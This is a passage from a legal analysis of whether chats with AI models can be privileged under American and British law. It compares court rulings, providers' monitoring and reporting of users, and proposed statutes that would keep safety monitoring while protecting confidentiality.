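The woman in Phoenix would need a privilege to keep her chats from her husband's lawyer, and a separate rule to keep them from the provider's staff. The table compares four ways other people might get to read a user's chats under American law.

| Event | Law that governs it now | What a privilege would change |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent in a lawsuit demands the chats | Discovery rules, plus the Stored Communications Act (if it applies) when the demand goes to the provider | The user could refuse, and a judge would settle any dispute |
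| The police serve a warrant on the provider | The Fourth Amendment and the Stored Communications Act | The provider would still hand over the chats, but someone would have to remove the privileged ones |
| The provider reads the chats | Its contract with the user, and privacy and consumer law | Nothing, unless the legislature added a limit |
| The provider reports the user to the police | Its own policies and the Act's emergency exception | Probably nothing at first, but prosecutors might be unable to use the chats at trial |

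A privilege changes little in the last two rows because it governs evidence in legal proceedings, and an OpenAI employee who opens a flagged chat is not taking part in one. The Stored Communications Act doesn't prevent this access either, because its ban on unauthorised access to stored messages exempts the company that runs the service. A legislature could therefore make every chat privileged and leave misuse monitoring as it is, which is roughly what Altman proposed.

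American law already protects some conversations that outsiders have heard. If the police tap a suspect's phone with a judge's permission and record a call to his lawyer, the federal wiretap statute preserves the call's privilege. But the suspect didn't know anyone was listening. Chatbot users accept terms in which the provider discloses that it may read what they write, so a court has to decide whether their conversations were ever confidential.

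### A jail telephone or an email account

In *Heppner*, Rakoff required that the client intended the communication to be confidential and that it was in fact kept confidential. He took this test from *United States v. Mejia* (2011). In that case, a prisoner called his sister on a line he knew the prison was recording, and the Second Circuit held that the call was not confidential. Rakoff also cited Stein's ruling in the *New York Times* case, although Stein treated users' privacy as worth some protection.

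The prison comparison is weak because a prison records calls partly to collect evidence against the people making them, whereas a chat provider stores conversations mainly so that users can return to them.

In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell compared chatbots to email instead, and Fischer adopted her reasoning in *Assini*. The law firm Jones Walker reads *Assini* as holding that using an AI tool does not give up confidentiality. But Fischer was deciding a claim about litigation materials, which stay protected unless an opponent is likely to see them.

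The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*, a task force report critical of *Heppner*, concedes that attorney-client privilege is easier to lose than work product protection. A judge could follow *Morgan* on work product and *Heppner* on privilege in the same case without contradicting herself.

### Providers that can open the mail

Dominguez Braswell relied on *Warshak*, the 2010 decision that requires a warrant for the contents of email. According to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the government had pointed out that Steven Warshak's email provider, NuVox, reserved a contractual right to access his messages. The Sixth Circuit was not persuaded and drew a comparison with a hotel, where guests keep their privacy even though staff may come in to clean or make repairs, according to ZwillGen's *Sixth Circuit Holds That Email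 Is Protected by the Fourth Amendment*.

The court left room for a different result if a provider announced that it would audit, inspect and monitor its subscribers' email. Chat providers come close to announcing this, so a prosecutor could cite *Warshak* against their users, though *Chatrie* has weakened that argument.

Even a clear Fourth Amendment right would not settle whether a conversation is privileged. The police need a warrant to open a letter in the post, but a client who repeats her lawyer's advice in a letter to a friend has probably waived the privilege. The New York City Bar Association therefore goes too far in treating the Fourth Amendment cases as a floor, so that a user who keeps her privacy against the police should not lose her privilege by using the same service. The comparison with mail helps chatbot users only if the provider is more like the postal service than the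 friend.

Workplace email is a closer match, because employers often monitor it and tell staff that they do. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Company* (2011), a woman used her work account to email her lawyer about suing her employer, which had warned staff that it might inspect their messages. A California appeals court held that the emails weren't privileged. It compared them to consulting a lawyer in the employer's conference room, in a loud voice, with the door open. It did not matter to the court whether the employer had read the emails. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), by contrast, New Jersey's supreme court protected emails that an employee sent from a company laptop through her own password-protected account.

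The reasoning in *Holmes* would weaken chatbot users' claims to privilege, because they have also been warned that their messages may be read. But the company that could read the emails in *Holmes* was also the woman's opponent in the case. The tenant's landlord cannot look at OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI has no stake in her eviction. *Holmes* poses the greatest risk to employees who use an employer's chatbot account to ask about suing that employer.

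### Lawyers' files in the cloud

Critics of *Heppner* prefer a comparison with cloud storage. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 477R (2017) lets lawyers send client information over the internet if they take reasonable precautions, and Roth and Wexler note that most state ethics opinions allow cloud storage on similar terms. Lawfare argues that courts already had this framework and that Rakoff gave too much weight to the wording of a privacy policy. Roth and Wexler add that the law does not expect clients to check their homes for wiretaps or study the technical fine print of an online service.

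These opinions are guidance for lawyers on avoiding professional discipline, and they do not bind a judge ruling on privilege. The New York City Bar Association also questions how far they apply to chatbots, which process the substance of a message rather than just store it.

A 2008 opinion from the New York State Bar Association's ethics committee addresses monitoring more directly. The committee allowed lawyers to use an email service whose computers scanned messages to show advertisements, because no person read the messages. It would have decided the other way if people had reviewed them, or if the provider had reserved a right to disclose them without the sender's permission or a court order. By that standard, a chat provider's automated scanning would be acceptable, but its human review and its voluntary reports to the police would not.

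Legislatures can change the standard. In California and New York, a privileged message does not lose its protection merely because the people who deliver it may have access to its contents. These statutes cover messages to a lawyer, not chats with a model, and California's did not protect the emails in *Holmes*, where the employer owned the system and had warned the employee about monitoring. A statute on AI chats would therefore have to provide expressly that announced safety monitoring does not defeat confidentiality. Arizona's bill had no such provision.

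### "In the public domain"

British judges have gone further than Rakoff. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), also known as *Munir*, three immigration judges in the Upper Tribunal examined the conduct of lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases. One of the lawyers, Tahir Mohammed, said during the hearing that he had pasted client emails and government decision letters into ChatGPT to improve or summarise them. The judges wrote that putting such documents into "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on the internet in the public domain" and waives privilege. They considered Microsoft Copilot safe because it was "closed source".

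The reasoning rests on a mistake about the technology. ChatGPT is not open source, which would mean that anyone could inspect and reuse its code. An uploaded letter does not appear on the internet unless the user publishes the chat. For this purpose, ChatGPT and Copilot differ in what each company's contract allows it to do with a customer's data. English courts also accept that a client can show a privileged document to someone in confidence, for a limited purpose, without losing the privilege against everyone else.

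Carter Camerons' *The court gave privilege and the court has taken privilege away* calls the decision the test case for England and Wales. But the judges were deciding whether to refer the lawyers to their regulators, and nobody claimed privilege over the uploaded documents. The decision's wording resembles October 2025 guidance, quoted by Carter Camerons, that judges should treat anything typed into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". That is sensible advice for judges handling court papers, but it doesn't accurately describe where the text goes. The barrister Peter Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that what happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read the ruling.

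The Chancellor of the High Court, a senior English judge, was more cautious in a speech that April, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). The Chancellor had asked ChatGPT whether a householder could sue a builder over a broken window, and noted that the same exchange with a lawyer would have been privileged. The Chancellor said that public chatbots "do not appear to be confidential", though there might be more to say about the facts. The Chancellor also found it hard to see how a lawyer's use of a secure AI system to help advise a client could affect the client's privilege.

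Even if a chatbot were perfectly confidential, Parliament would probably have to create a privilege for AI advice in Britain. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court refused to extend lawyers' privilege to accountants who give tax advice. Patent agents have a privilege because Parliament gave them one in 1988.

### Scanning, training and reading

Anthropic's privacy policy covered several activities that pose different levels of risk to a user's secrets, but Rakoff treated them all as one reason to deny confidentiality.

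Automated scanning is the least intrusive form of monitoring. When a classifier marks a message as harmless, nobody learns what it said. Spam filters scan email in the same way, and email can still be privileged, so this kind of scanning does not by itself destroy confidentiality.

Training uses a chat to improve the provider's product. The New York City Bar Association explains that answering a prompt does not change the model; only a later training run can. Langan and colleagues point out that the risk of another user extracting one person's secret is small but not zero. In most disputes, the log on the provider's servers matters far more than the model. Training is the easiest of these activities to give up, because a provider can stop training on a user's chats and still scan them for threats. Many services let users opt out of training, and Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant’s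 Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool* notes that Rakoff did not consider what difference opting out might make.

Human review is harder to reconcile with a privilege because a person learns the secret. Yet interpreters and lawyers' secretaries routinely hear privileged information. Courts accept this because these people help the client get advice and are expected to keep quiet. A provider's reviewer is looking for danger and may call the police. But a therapist may also call the police, and Hayes kept his privilege even though his social worker had warned him that this could happen.

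This suggests that privilege should depend on how much a provider's staff may disclose, rather than on whether they may read the conversation. A reviewer who can report only threats to life is in much the same position as the therapist. Anthropic had claimed a much wider power to disclose users' data without a subpoena, and this supported Rakoff's conclusion better than the training did.

Relying too heavily on such clauses is risky. The New York City Bar Association notes that privacy policies are mostly notices required by law, and that every company must obey a court order whether or not its policy says so. If honest warnings defeat privilege, a provider that discloses less will leave its users with a stronger claim to it.

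### Rules that would allow both

Swire suggests a privilege for services that declare themselves legal or medical, which would not affect ordinary chatbots or their monitoring. There is a precedent in British law, which gave a privilege to patent agents, an occupation the common law had left out. A declared service could also have its own reviewers, bound by professional duties, though Swire did not suggest this. Courts could adopt Roth and Wexler's necessity test without a new statute, but it would not help people who have no lawyer.

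The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that legal protection for AI conversations could depend on providers accepting duties of secrecy. Where encryption does not already keep a provider from reading chats, the contract terms in the *Morgan* protective order could serve as a model for those duties. They limit what the provider may do and require any outside company it needs to run the service to accept equally strict terms.

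Dominguez Braswell wrote those terms for an employer's documents, so applying them to users' own conversations would extend them. They would also need an exception for emergencies, because as written they don't allow a provider to report a threat it finds. A statute could permit providers to report threats to life and protect those that do so in good faith, as many states protect therapists.

A provider could also be **allowed to warn but not to testify**. *Purcell* established this rule for lawyers in Massachusetts, and *Hayes* and *Chase* did so for therapists in federal court. Extending it to chat companies is an inference from those cases. The police could act on a reported message, but prosecutors could not use it against the user unless the crime-fraud exception applied. The rule would have to cover copies of the message that the police obtained later. Otherwise, a detective could use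 the report to get a warrant for the same chat. The rule need not cover other evidence that the police find by following up the message, such as a can of petrol in a hallway. Federal appeals courts have generally let prosecutors use evidence found by following up a privileged statement.

A judge could review reported chats before the police make further use of them. Under the wiretap statute, when someone's life is in immediate danger, the police may start listening without an order if they apply for one within 48 hours. A similar rule for chats would let officers read the reported messages at once. A judge would then decide within two days whether the officers could read more of the log, and would rule on any claim of privilege before a trial.

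Federal law on addiction treatment could be a model for limiting the use of safety logs. Clinics keep detailed records of their patients' drug use, which may be a crime. Staff can share the records in a medical emergency and can report a patient who threatens them. But without the patient's consent or a special court order, nobody may use the records to prosecute that patient. A similar rule would let an AI provider keep flagged chats long enough to assess a danger, but not train on them or use them to sell advertising. It would also bar other people's lawyers from demanding them.

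| Rule | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege only for declared services | People who use those services, and judges, who can tell more easily which chats are covered | People who confide in whatever chatbot is already open |
| Secrecy duties on providers | Users, whether or not they ever go to court | Providers, which lose training data and can be sued for leaks |
| Warning without testimony | Users whose words would otherwise convict them | Prosecutors who have little evidence besides the chat |
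| A judge's review of reported chats | People whom providers report by mistake | Police and courts, which must act quickly on more applications |
| Limits on the use of safety logs | Users whose chats the software flags | Civil litigants who want the logs as evidence |

### Three cases under these rules

Heppner would have gained nothing from limits on Anthropic's logs, since the FBI found his chats at his home. Secrecy duties would have removed Rakoff's objection to the privacy policy, but not his objection that Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner already had a form of judicial review, because the government agreed not to read the documents until Rakoff had ruled. Only a change in what the privilege covers could have helped him. If he had used a declared legal service, prosecutors would have lost 31 documents that he wrote after learning he was a target, but kept the company's records and the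 testimony of everyone he had dealt with. That is a modest loss, and a defendant who could not afford Heppner's lawyers would benefit equally.

Permission to warn would not by itself have changed the outcome in Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI believed it was free to report Van Rootselaar and chose not to. Secrecy duties might have made the company more hesitant, so it is important to protect good-faith reports.

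A different use of judges might have helped. The psychiatrist in *Smith v. Jones* was unsure whether he could reveal what he knew, so he asked a court. A statute could let a provider do the same when its reviewers think a threat is credible but not imminent, with a lawyer appointed to argue for the user. The courts could handle OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals a quarter, even if every one went to a judge. A judge in June 2025 might still have refused permission, particularly if Van Rootselaar had named no school. But someone outside the company would have made the decision, if the law let reviewers apply without their managers' approval.

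If the rule barred only use *against the user*, as the law on addiction records does, the victims' families could still use the chats in their lawsuits against OpenAI. A limit on safety logs would also have to allow this, or OpenAI could invoke its users' privacy to hide its own mistakes.

The Lee County case would change the most if warning without testimony applied to every chat. Anthropic could still report the woman who wrote that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office, and deputies could still go to her home. But prosecutors could not use her messages, and little in the public account suggests they have other evidence of a threat. Without such evidence, the state could not punish her for the threat, and she would avoid a possible 15-year sentence. A privilege for declared services would not cover her messages, because she was not asking for advice.

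Montiel's exception for statements that are themselves crimes would let the prosecution go ahead. In Florida it would also defeat the rule in most cases, because a written threat of a mass shooting is itself the crime, and such threats are what providers report. A narrower exception could apply only when the user meant someone to receive the threat. Auster would still lose under that test, since he used his therapist to pressure the people who managed his claim. The Florida woman, who called her chats a diary, would have a good chance of keeping them out of court.
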